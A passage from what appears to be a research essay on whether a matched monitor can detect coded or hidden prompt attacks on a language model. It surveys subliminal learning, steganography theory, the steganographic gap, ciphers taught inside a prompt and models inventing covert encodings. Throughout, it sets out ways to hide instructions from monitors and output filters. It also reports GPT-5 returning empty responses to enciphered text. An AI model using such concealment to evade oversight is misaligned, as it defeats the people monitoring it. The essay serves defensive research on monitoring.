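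Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. They reported that medium-sized add-ons transferred a preference best and that training all the weights didn't transfer it at all. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found instead that the smallest add-ons worked best when the learning rate was tuned separately for each size. With 25,800 number lists, students named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time when all the weights were trained. Other ways of limiting how much a model can change had a similar effect, so LoRA itself is not the cause.

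Another finding by Nief and colleagues is more relevant to monitors. They trained a student to prefer wolves while it had Qwen's usual system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most 13.1% when tested with no system prompt, which is not far above the original model's 8.9%. Testing only without the system prompt would therefore have missed most of the effect.

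In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that the trait travels through the structure of the weights and not through meaning, so an ordinary audit of the training data would miss it. This view fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that number lists passed on a trait only if teacher and student came from the same base model, though Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer between different ones. In a related experiment, where the teacher answered ordinary questions instead of continuing lists, preferences also passed between unrelated models. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and people and language models could often spot them. It seems that a trait passes easily between unrelated models only when the training data contains readable traces of it.

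Subliminal learning acts through training, in which thousands of examples gradually change the student's weights. So it doesn't refute a claim about prompts.

However, one version works through a prompt. Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggest in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that a model has too few internal dimensions to keep all its tokens separate, so making one token more likely can also make an unrelated one more likely. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. The prompt was readable but contained nothing about cats. They found such an effect for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

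### Reacting to a text and reporting what it does

A defender of the argument can correctly point out that a copy of the target would react to the same input, but reacting to a text does not mean being able to report its effect. If the prompt about the number 23 makes the target favour cats, it will make the copy favour cats too. When asked to explain the prompt, however, the copy will probably say that it is about a number. To discover the effect, someone has to ask the copy for its favourite animal.

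*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) found a similar separation inside models. Velmurugan ran pairs of prompts with different numbers, copied the activations at the answer position from one run into the other partway through the computation, and checked which prompt the final answer followed. A score of 0 means the copied activations had no influence on the answer, and a score of 1 means, roughly, that they decided it. Halfway through the network, the score was 0.04 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

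Velmurugan also tried to read the preferred animal from the activations by applying the model's own output layer to them early. In the larger model, this signal reached half its final strength only about 74% of the way through, by which point the activations already largely controlled the answer. Velmurugan did not ask the models to explain themselves, and a better method might read the activations sooner, but the experiment shows that information can guide a model's behaviour without being easy to read.

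The reply still supports a version of the first premise, because a monitor can predict what the target will do instead of interpreting the message. A reader who can run the target will predict "cat" after the prompt about 23 and will usually be right, while a reader who can't run it has no reason to think of cats. In this sense, even a meaningless string carries information for a matched monitor, which can use the target's own reaction as one way to decode it.

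To use that decoder, though, the monitor has to run the copy on exactly what the target receives. Adding a question such as "Is this an attack?" changes the context, and Nief and colleagues' wolf example shows how much that can matter. The target's answers also vary from run to run, so trial runs can miss an attack. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, a single trial run misses it 90% of the time, and ten independent runs all miss it about 35% of the time.

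Monitoring the target model avoids both problems. If a string of gibberish gets the museum's chatbot to reveal where the prize is, an output filter can check the answer without having to interpret the string. A probe can flag an attack even earlier. The role probes' readings predicted which attacks would succeed before the model wrote anything.

Neither helps much when the effect looks ordinary. An irrelevant remark on a web page might make the chatbot recommend the first café on its list. Both the remark and the recommendation are harmless, so a monitor could read them perfectly and find nothing to block. To detect the influence, the monitor would have to run the chatbot many times with and without the remark and compare the answers.

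## Can a hidden message reach the target and escape an equal monitor?

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through letters that the warden reads. The warden will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds any sign of a code, so Alice has to write letters that look ordinary to him but convey the plan to Bob. This "prisoners' problem", published in 1984, is still the usual way to introduce steganography. In an attack on a language model, the attacker is Alice, the target is Bob and the monitor is the warden. But Alice and Bob usually share a secret key, which an outside attacker and a target normally don't.

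### How well hidden is a letter?

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden as someone who tests a hypothesis. He sees a letter and has to decide whether it is innocent or contains a secret. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that Alice sends the letter *x* when she has nothing to hide, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that she sends it when she does. Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

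*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible letters. If *D* is zero, the secret is perfectly hidden, because innocent and altered letters have the same distribution and the warden can only guess. If *D* is above zero, it limits how well he can do. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the secrets, which is 93% when *D* is 0.1.

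Suppose Alice ends half of her innocent letters with "love" and half with "regards", but uses "love" in three quarters of the letters that contain a secret. *D* is then about 0.21 bits. One letter is only weak evidence against her, but the evidence accumulates. If she hides something in every letter and the warden accepts a small, fixed rate of false accusations, his chance of missing her can eventually fall by about 13% with each additional letter.

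Whether a message is hidden depends on what ordinary messages look like. A message encrypted with a one-time pad looks like random bits, so by Cachin's definition it is perfectly hidden among other random bits. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. A chatbot's developer can't ban everything that looks random, because programmers do paste encoded data into their prompts.

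In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, gave a definition for wardens with limited computing power. The journal version, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, gives the warden every advantage except the key. He knows the hiding method, the probabilities of innocent letters and everything Alice has sent before, and he may even choose the secrets she hides. His advantage is

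|Pr(he answers "hidden" when there is a secret) − Pr(he answers "hidden" when there is none)|.

A method of hiding messages in letters is secure if no warden who computes efficiently can detect them with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Hopper and colleagues proved that such methods exist if Alice, the sender, can draw samples of ordinary letters and if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If so, the comprehensibility argument fails when the attacker and target share a secret key, because a monitor as capable as the target but without the key might not notice that there was a message.

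### Hiding bits in a choice of words

Language models make this kind of hiding practical for text because they supply the probabilities of ordinary-looking continuations. The sender uses the hidden bits to choose each token, and the receiver recomputes the probabilities to recover the bits (Fleshman, 2026, *STEALTH*).

For example, suppose a model has written "We had lunch by the" and gives "lake" a probability of one half and "river" and "sea" one quarter each. The sender writes "lake" if the next hidden bit is 0, "river" if the next two are 10, and "sea" if they are 11. If the hidden bits look random, each word appears as often as it would in innocent text. The choice carries 1.5 bits on average, which equals its Shannon entropy, the limit for a perfectly hidden message. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents methods that keep the message perfectly hidden and come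 close to this limit over long texts.

The sender needs a key for two reasons. First, the bits of a real message such as "noon" aren't random, so the sender has to encrypt them to look random. Second, the warden may have the same language model, which would let him extract bits from any text, innocent or not, and only the key distinguishes an encrypted message from noise. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* notes that hidden data that already looks like noise can avoid detection without a key. This is little use to an attacker, though, because the target has to turn the noise back into an instruction, and if it can do that without a key, a monitor that is a copy of the target can too.

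*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports that most such methods also require both parties to have full access to the same language model. A difference in hardware alone can change the probabilities enough to ruin the decoding, but Fleshman presents a scheme that works even when the two parties use different models.

The receiver in these schemes is a program that runs a language model and applies a key to the result. A chatbot with the text in its prompt would see only the cover message about a lunch by the lake. Perfectly hidden text is therefore a poor way to attack a chatbot, unless the chatbot has the key and can run the decoding program as a tool.

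### Attackers without a shared key

In Hopper and colleagues' model, the warden has everything Bob has except the key, so if there is no key, the warden can read anything Bob can. An outside attacker can only give the target a key in the prompt or rely on a public convention such as rot13, and a matched monitor sees the same prompt and knows the same conventions.

The monitor might miss the message because it doesn't apply the convention, but the target could miss it for the same reason. If a visitor sends the museum's chatbot a shopping list whose first letters spell a question, both the chatbot and the monitor may treat it as an ordinary shopping list. The chatbot will read the first letters only because of a hint in the prompt, which the monitor also receives, or a habit, which a copy of the chatbot shares.

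There are three exceptions:

- **Secrets planted by training.** An attacker who can influence the target's training can give it a private code, and *Trojan-Speak* reports that a text filter missed more than 99% of messages in such a code, while detectors that read the target's activations caught almost all of them.
- **Private context.** The target may be able to look up something that the monitor can't, such as the visitor's ticket number.
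- **A private key held by the target.** von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, showed that people who have never exchanged a secret can still send each other hidden messages. The sender uses a key that the receiver has published, and only the receiver has the matching private key. A chatbot with access to a private key and decryption software could receive messages this way, and a monitor would need access to the same key.

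### The steganographic gap

Outside these exceptions, what matters is how much more one reader gets from a text than another. Anwar and colleagues designed the steganographic gap to measure this. They object to the older definitions because these require a known distribution of innocent text, which nobody has for the reasoning that language models write. Instead they compare how well two readers perform with the text. Let *I*(key) be the usable information that a message gives its intended reader (the improvement in that reader's score), and *I*(no key) what it gives a comparable reader without the key. The gap is

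Δ = *I*(key) − *I*(no key),

and the normalised gap is

Δ / *I*(key) = 1 − *I*(no key) / *I*(key).

Suppose a museum visitor sends one of four equally likely requests in code, and only one of two readers has the key. Without the message, each reader would guess correctly 25% of the time. With it, the reader with the key is right 95% of the time and the other reader 39%. They gain 70 and 14 percentage points, so the gap is 56 points. The normalised gap is 56/70, or 0.8, which means that 80% of the usable information is available only to the reader with the key. The normalised gap can't exceed 1, but it is negative if the reader without the key gains more.

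Anwar and colleagues prove that their measure agrees with Cachin's in one special case, where the two readers have to say whether a letter contains a secret, half of all letters do, and the reader with the key always knows. If the other reader has unlimited computing power, the normalised gap is 1 − *TV*, where *TV* is the total variation distance, half the sum of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)| over all letters. For Alice's "love" and "regards", *TV* is 0.25, so the gap is 0.75. If the secrets are perfectly hidden, the gap is 1.

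### Rot13, code words and reading time

In most of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a model writes out its reasoning and then uses it to answer a question, so the writer is also the intended reader. This setup is harder for a monitor than an attack by an outsider, because the writer and reader share all their training.

The simplest experiment scrambled a growing share of the words with rot13. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote reasoning for three sets of questions: keeping track of a coin through a series of flips, school maths, and harder maths, science and business problems. A second copy received the scrambled version, with numbers spelled out so that rot13 would affect them too. It answered correctly this often:

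| Words in rot13 | Coin flips | School maths | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 70% |
| Half | 91% | 67% | 56% |
| 80% | 73% | 39% | 46% |
| All | 51% | 28% | 42% |
| No reasoning supplied | 52% | 32% | 44% |

The normalised gap rose from about 0 to 1 because fully scrambled reasoning helped no more than no reasoning, so the measure responds to the strength of a code. But the result doesn't show that a target can read rot13 when an equal monitor can't, because the intended reader always received the plain text. The other copy also had to answer at once, without writing out a decoded version first.

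In the next experiment, both readers received the same text. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the coin task. The plain version used ordinary words. The two-word version wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The four-word version could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When a version read its own text, the gap was about zero. Otherwise the normalised gaps were:

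| Writer | Reader without the full code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word version | Plain version | 0.92 |
| Two-word version | Plain version | 0.70 |
| Four-word version | Two-word version | 0.29 |

In each of the last two rows, the reader doesn't know two of the code words, but the gaps are very different, so the number of unknown words is a poor guide to how much a monitor will miss. Perhaps a reader who already knows that "Sun" means heads can work out the other words from how the writer uses them.

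These codes also became easier to read with more time. When Anwar and colleagues made two untrained models reason for longer about text from the two-word version, the gap shrank, and the models more often worked out explicitly that "Sun" stood for heads. So part of the original gap arose because the models had to answer immediately. A monitor with enough time can solve a code like this as it would a puzzle, but more time wouldn't help it read a message that depended on a proper secret key.

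### A cipher that GPT-5 would not read

A more realistic test used GPT-4.1. Anwar and colleagues trained it to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs. The trained model solved programming problems while planting a flaw that only one secret input would trigger, and it discussed that input in its enciphered reasoning. Several models then had to find the input from the reasoning. They succeeded this often:

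| Training examples | Trained model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 52% | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 74% | 71% | 42% | 51% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 87% | 92% | 46% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 87% | 80% | 71% | 30% | 41% |
| 6,000 | 24% | 25% | 27% | 0% | 15% |

Ordinary GPT-4.1, which had never seen the cipher, did almost as well as the trained model, but GPT-5, a newer model, did much worse. Anwar and colleagues found that GPT-5 often returned an empty response to enciphered text, even when told clearly that the task was to decode it, and they suspect that its safety training was the cause. They also suggest that GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it shares learned patterns with the trained model.

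The comprehensibility argument therefore requires a monitor that can read the particular text as well as the target can, and a more advanced model isn't always better at this. When the monitor returns an empty response, a developer could still stop the attack by blocking every such message, but this would produce more false positives.

The cipher left numbers unchanged, and the secret inputs were mostly numbers. Anwar and colleagues excluded cases in which the whole input appeared in plain text, but a reader may still have needed to decode very little.

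The normalised gap can also mislead here. After 6,000 examples, it was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.30 for GPT-4.1-mini, although both found the secret at least as often as the trained model. They could sometimes guess the secret from the programming problem alone, so they gained less from the reasoning. The gap of 1.00 for GPT-5 is also less impressive than it looks, because by then even the trained model found only 24% of the secrets.

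### Public and private codes

A text can follow a code without hiding anything from a capable reader. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. The correct decision was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but the summary wasn't supposed to mention nationality. The model learned to describe Welsh applicants positively and English applicants negatively.

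The original model, without this training, predicted the decision correctly from the summaries 88% of the time, the same as the trained model. The original model also gained more from the summaries, so the normalised gap was −1. Neither model could name the nationality, but anyone could see from the tone what the decision should be, so a monitor needs no key to a public code like this. Anwar and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one by Farquhar and colleagues. They add that the model in that experiment moved from a public code to a private one after much longer training.

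They also trained a larger model on six private codes for the same kind of summary. In these tests English applicants got the loan and Welsh applicants didn't, and someone who looked only at the finances would have been right about 70% of the time. One code put the headings in upper case for English applicants and lower case for Welsh ones. Another used the word "employment" for one group and "job" for the other. The intended reader made the right decision every time with all six codes. A reader trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48% and 74% of the time. Its input included the headings, but it hadn't been trained on what their case meant.

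### Rewriting a message to remove its secret

During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained a secret, as Hopper and colleagues recount. A modern censor can have a language model paraphrase a text. Anwar and colleagues tested this on the six loan codes with two paraphrasers, one told to keep every detail and the structure, and the other told to destroy any possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The intended reader's accuracy, 100% on the original texts, changed as follows:

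| Difference between English and Welsh applicants | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed list | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

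Heavy rewriting can destroy a code hidden in the form of a text, but not one hidden in its meaning, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve. Heavy rewriting also introduces mistakes. A model that compared the versions found damaged content in 16% of heavy paraphrases and 3% of light ones. In one case, an applicant's annual expenses became monthly expenses of the same amount.

A paraphraser can do better if it is trained to reduce the gap between the four-word version and the plain version. Anwar and colleagues trained one this way on the coin task, with a penalty whenever the four-word version's answers got worse. It learned to replace the code words with "heads" and "tails". The plain version's gain from the text rose from 4 to 48 percentage points, while the four-word version's stayed at 51. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers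 left the gap at 0.91.

The training depended on seeing how the intended reader responded. A developer protecting a chatbot can see this, since the intended reader is the developer's own model. But the developer also needs examples of the code, so this method suits known codes better than new ones.

### When the measure can be used

Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the steganographic gap:

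1. The auditor can intercept the message and show it separately to both readers.
2. The auditor can observe how the readers respond without letting them do anything irreversible.
3. The message has its effect during the test.

A developer can usually meet the first two by running copies of the chatbot in an isolated environment. The third is harder to guarantee. If a hidden instruction makes the chatbot reveal the prize's location next Tuesday, a test on Monday will show no gap.

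The auditor also has to choose a question and know the right answer, so the gap can be used to evaluate monitors on prepared examples but not to filter live traffic. Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of questions is enough. For any such list, a sender who shares a key with the reader can hide a message that produces a gap only on some question outside the list. In the proof, the sender takes a random bit unrelated to the listed questions, encrypts it with a one-time pad and adds it to the text. The encrypted bit helps nobody answer those questions, but the reader with the key can say what the bit is. Adding questions still reduces the number of messages that the sender can hide unnoticed.

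A positive gap can also arise when nothing is hidden. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, a competent reader uses a noisy measurement to predict a yes or a no with 69% accuracy, while a reader that always answers yes gets 50%. The gap exists only because the second reader is incompetent. They suggest comparing several readers of different ability, since a gap that persists with capable readers is better evidence of a code. If a model has information about the test, it might also act as if it can't understand its own code, which would make the gap look smaller.

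### What models can hide and recover

Models can use simple codes without special training, though not reliably. Zolkowski and colleagues reported early signs of this in 2025. Anwar and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse as the text becomes longer or more complex. Zolkowski and colleagues also had models pass each other hidden messages, and counted a failure whenever the receiving model couldn't reconstruct the original. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Tailor, Pan and colleagues point out that either model may have caused such a failure, since the sender may not have hidden the message at all.

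Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 2,400 answers to ordinary requests, such as for travel advice, while hiding a short message according to a rule in the prompt. Each model then tried to recover the messages from its own texts, given the same rule. A program checked whether each text contained its message, to separate failures to hide a message from failures to recover it. In 168 of the 7,200 texts, the message was there but the model missed it.

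The models had trouble following even simple rules for hiding a message. When the first letters of successive sentences had to spell the message, Gemini got every letter right in 374 of 400 texts, Claude in 221 and GPT in 210. When only every other sentence counted, GPT succeeded in just 17 and failed mostly because its texts were too short. None of the three was its developer's strongest model, so larger ones may do better.

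The most important result for monitors came from a rule that required the models to hide messages in binary code but didn't specify how to put the zeros and ones into the text. Gemini recovered 331 of its 400 messages, although the program had found no zeros or ones in the texts. Tailor and colleagues then discovered that many of the texts encoded the digits in word lengths, with an even number of letters for 0 and an odd number for 1. Others used words beginning with A to M for one digit and N to Z for the other. Counting similar patterns under other rules, they found 706 texts with messages in a form the instructions hadn't specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of them. The same checks found none of 1,500 unrelated messages, so the patterns are unlikely to be coincidental.

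The other models mostly couldn't read these texts. From 158 texts that encoded binary digits as word lengths, 153 of them written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT recovered 19 and Claude recovered one. All three had the same texts and rule, and all three could read ordinary Base64 almost perfectly. Gemini seems to have habitually filled in the missing part of the rule in a certain way, which worked like a key. A monitor that is a copy of Gemini would share that habit, but an equally capable monitor from another developer might not.

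The other models failed partly because they didn't know where to look. On 72 of Gemini's texts, explaining how to find the hidden symbols raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. GPT reconstructed all 72 messages when given the correct symbols, so its remaining problem was extracting the symbols from the text.

Gemini's own readings weren't always accurate, however. When Tailor and colleagues edited some texts to replace the whole hidden message, Gemini reported the new one in 48 of 49 cases. But when they changed a single letter of the message, it reported the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in four. It may have been correcting what looked like a spelling mistake. A monitor that did this could report that a visitor had asked about the "price" when the hidden word was "prize". If the monitor were a copy of the target, though, both would often misread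 the word in the same way.

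## What if the prompt teaches the target a new code?

An attacker who shares no secret with the target can invent a code and explain it in the prompt. Suppose a visitor tells the museum's chatbot that "grandmother" now means "the prize" and "living" means "hidden", and then asks, "Where is grandmother living?" The chatbot may well understand through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from its prompt without any change to its weights.

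No developer can have trained a monitor on this code, because it didn't exist until the prompt defined it. Wei and colleagues worried about languages and encodings that safety training had overlooked. A developer could list those and collect examples of them, but couldn't list all the codes that users might make up.

However, nobody trained the chatbot on the code either. It learned what "grandmother" means from one line of the prompt, and a monitor that receives the same line can use it to decode the word too.

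This reply works only if the monitor receives the whole context. A filter that checks each message on its own would see only a polite question about a relative. The lesson that taught the code may be twenty messages back, in an attached file, or in the chatbot's stored memory.

A visitor may also give examples of the code without stating the rule. Two equally capable readers can then infer different rules, much as Claude and GPT mostly failed to follow Gemini's reading of an incomplete instruction. A copy of the target is therefore again the safest monitor.

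### When the monitor misses the lesson

A monitor that never receives the lesson may still be able to break the code. Suppose the visitor teaches the chatbot a scrambled alphabet, in which each letter stands for another, and the monitor receives the coded messages but not the alphabet. There are 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ possible alphabets, so the key contains log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits.

Almost every wrong alphabet turns the message into gibberish, which helps the codebreaker. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In English it carries only about 1.5, because the earlier letters of a text make the next one easier to guess. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. Each further letter of coded text therefore divides the number of alphabets that still produce plausible English by 2^3.2, or about 9. After *n* letters, the number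 left is roughly

2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*).

This is about 10¹⁷ after 10 letters and 22 million after 20, and it falls below one at 28 letters. Claude Shannon defined this length, the unicity distance, in 1949. In general it is

*U* = *H*(*K*) / *D*,

where *H*(*K*) is the number of bits in the key and *D* is the redundancy per letter. "Where is the prize hidden?" has 21 letters, so on its own it might still have several possible readings, but a second question in the same alphabet would take the total past 28. Some letters of the alphabet may not have appeared by then, but a reader doesn't need them to decode the messages.

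The formula gives the message length at which only one sensible solution remains, but finding that solution can still be infeasible. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has a unicity distance of 40 letters of English, yet no computer could try all 2¹²⁸ keys. The figure of 28 letters is an average for ordinary English. A list of names and numbers is less redundant, so it would have to be longer to have only one solution. The codebreaker also has to know the language and the type of cipher.

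Even skilled people find short coded messages hard to break. The Playfair cipher, which replaces pairs of letters with other pairs, has a unicity distance of about 23 letters. In a series of public challenges that ended in 2019, a solver broke a 50-letter message on the day it appeared, but a 28-letter message took two months.

A language model may fail to decipher much longer texts. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters of 150 passages in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. They told GPT-5.1 to guess the language, work out the cipher, decode the passage and then translate it. The decoded text was hardly closer to the original than random text would be, and for four of the five languages the model usually guessed that the original was in English. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that a model with suitable training, better instructions and more text might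 succeed.

Suitable training seems to help. *ALICE* (2025) describes a small neural network that decodes such ciphers in a single pass, after training on about 10⁻²⁴ of the possible alphabets. That is only hundreds or a few thousand alphabets, so the network must have learned a general method. A monitor can therefore learn to break a family of codes without having seen the particular code an attacker invents.

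Models with tools and time can do far more. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the source code of real cryptographic schemes and asked them to write working attacks. Of 49 schemes with known practical attacks, the weakest model broke 32 and the strongest 42. Models still can't break the ciphers in everyday use, such as AES, at full strength. A monitor that has to check a message while the user waits can't spend hours on it, but it could pass suspicious text to a slower system.

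### Learning a code from examples

The main reply depends on the target and the monitor both being able to learn the code from the prompt, so it matters how well models can do this. This is hard to measure, partly because a model may seem to have learned a code when it has only guessed the meaning from the words left in plain language.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, found a way to separate the two. They replaced part of the vocabulary in a set of worked examples and in the question that followed. In the reversible version, a word always had the same replacement, so that "school" might become "apple" throughout. In the irreversible version, they drew a new random replacement each time the word occurred. Both versions leave the same words untouched, but only the first has a code to learn. The difference in accuracy is therefore a measure of learning. With 20 examples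 in the prompt, the reversible version changed accuracy by this many percentage points:

| Task (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Judging product reviews (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Completing a passage (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

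The gains are small but appear in 13 of the 16 cases. On product reviews, Llama's gain rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with 50, as expected if the model was learning the code. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was more accurate on both versions, but the gap between the two versions was no larger.

These models were small, and they had to learn the code and do the task at the same time. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested decoding alone. Its 2,358 problems came from encoding 262 short texts with each of nine ciphers. Each prompt contained three texts with their coded versions, and the model had to decode a fourth without a single wrong character. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded 45% of the time, OpenAI's o1 41%, and GPT-4o less than 10%. Familiarity with the cipher made a large difference. Claude decoded 83% of the texts in rot13 but only 2%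 in the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a keyword.

Naming the cipher in the prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 32 points, but Claude's by only 5. A hint about which kind of code to expect may help some monitors a lot.

Models also tended to decode part of a text and guess the rest. When Li and colleagues added noise to texts that had been easy to predict, Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%. Guessing is less of a problem for a monitor, which only needs to know whether a request is forbidden. But a monitor that guesses could easily get a name or a number wrong, and sometimes the decision depends on that detail.

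The models in that test date from early 2025 or before. Later models can apply a new code well if the prompt states the rules and there are few of them. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages, put the complete vocabulary and grammar in the prompt, and asked models to translate from one language to the other. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini were both almost always exactly right on the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, but accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew. A smaller, cheaper monitor may therefore follow a simple code as well as the target does. As with any monitor weaker than the target, an attacker could try a code too complicated for it to follow, but the target would then misread more of the messages too.

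A whole language is even harder to learn from a prompt. In their main experiment, Bafna and colleagues presented the scrambled languages to GPT-5.1 as newly discovered ones and supplied word meanings, three sample translations and notes on grammar. This help improved its translations into English, but only 12% of them scored better than the worst possible mark on a measure that counts errors. Only 1% of its translations into the scrambled languages did so.

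*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models usually read invented languages, such as Klingon, better than they write them. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped a 9-billion-parameter model most with languages whose words don't resemble those of any natural language. A dictionary that an attacker put in the prompt would help a monitor in the same way.

### Reading a code and working in it

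Many attacks require the target to write in the code as well as read it. If only the request is in code, an output filter can still read the plain answer. To get past that filter, an attacker needs a coded answer that is good enough to use.

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to 10 models to reason in each of 28 ciphers and measured their accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy could drop sharply even when a model could accurately translate the same cipher into English. Leading models reasoned well in rot13 but struggled with less familiar ciphers, and their reasoning in ciphers improved only slowly with more fine-tuning data.

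Some models can't reason in even a simple code like rot13. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, a 2025 paper, reports that prompting failed to get four open-weight models to reason legibly in rot13, even about the capital of Hawaii, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it.

A visitor who asks for the prize's location loses little by requesting the answer in code, since the chatbot already knows the location and only has to write a few words. But if the chatbot has to work through a long puzzle in an unfamiliar code, it is more likely to make a mistake, and the visitor may have no way to tell. Guo and colleagues also found that models reason better in ciphers that are more common in pre-training data. This is a problem for an attacker, because a monitor with similar training data will probably know those ciphers too.

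These results apply only partly to attacks, because Guo and colleagues studied whether a model could hide its own reasoning. A target under attack doesn't have to reason in code. It can solve the puzzle in plain English and translate only the result, which is much easier. The plain reasoning would then appear in its chain of thought, but that helps the defender only if the monitor reads it. An attacker can also keep trying until one answer works. But an outsider usually can't fine-tune the target on the code, so the attacker has to rely on whatever the target learns from the prompt.

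Developers also can't count on future models being bad at codes. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues found that models that are better at decoding are also more vulnerable to attacks in user-defined codes.

### Blocking whatever the monitor can't read

A developer could block all text that the monitor can't read instead of trying to decode it. This rule would probably be acceptable for the museum's chatbot, because few visitors have a good reason to send it a coded message. In a general assistant, the same rule would block many more legitimate messages.

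Programmers often paste hashes into their prompts. A hash is a string computed from a file, used to check whether two copies of the file are identical. Nobody can recover the file from its hash, so neither the monitor nor the target can read a real hash, and it can't convey an instruction. But a coded instruction can look like a hash. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to find out whether the target can decode the string, for example by asking a copy of the target.

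Encoded files are easier to deal with. A simple program can decode a Base64 file for the monitor. Even the target can't read an encrypted file unless it has the key and a decryption tool. If it has both, the monitor can check the tool's output.

Rare languages are the hardest case, because a monitor may be unable to distinguish them from codes. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) showed three models 16 translated sentences in each of 195 languages and asked them to name the language. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, named 80% of them and the worst named 59%. Longer samples hardly helped. A rule against unrecognised languages would therefore have blocked 39 languages with the best model as the monitor and 79 with the worst. These figures are only a rough guide to how many languages a monitor can't read, since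 a model may be able to read some of a language it can't name.

The researchers then scrambled the letters of the 127 languages that use the Latin alphabet, replacing vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants so that the result still looked like a natural language. GPT-5.6 Luna could now name only 3% to 4% of the languages. A monitor reading such a text might be unable to tell whether it was a cipher or the user's native language. Invented languages can also look like ciphers. "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf" is the beginning of a sentence about human rights in Kotava, a language designed for international use.

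The number of false alarms depends on who uses the service. If one harmless message in 200 contained something unreadable, the rule would wrongly block 5,000 messages in every million, about ten times as many as Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged in total. The false alarms would also be spread unevenly, since a speaker of a rare language might have every message blocked.

Treating unreadable text as a reason to look more closely is less disruptive than blocking it outright. The developer can send the text to a larger monitor with more time, which often makes a code easier to read, or have the chatbot ask the user what it says. The developer can also let the target reply and block the reply only if it is unreadable too. An innocent user who pastes in a hash usually wants a readable answer, so this rule would let it through, but it could block a translation into a rare language.

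Even the strictest version of the rule would miss codes made of ordinary words, such as "Where is grandmother living?"

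## How much does a weaker monitor miss?

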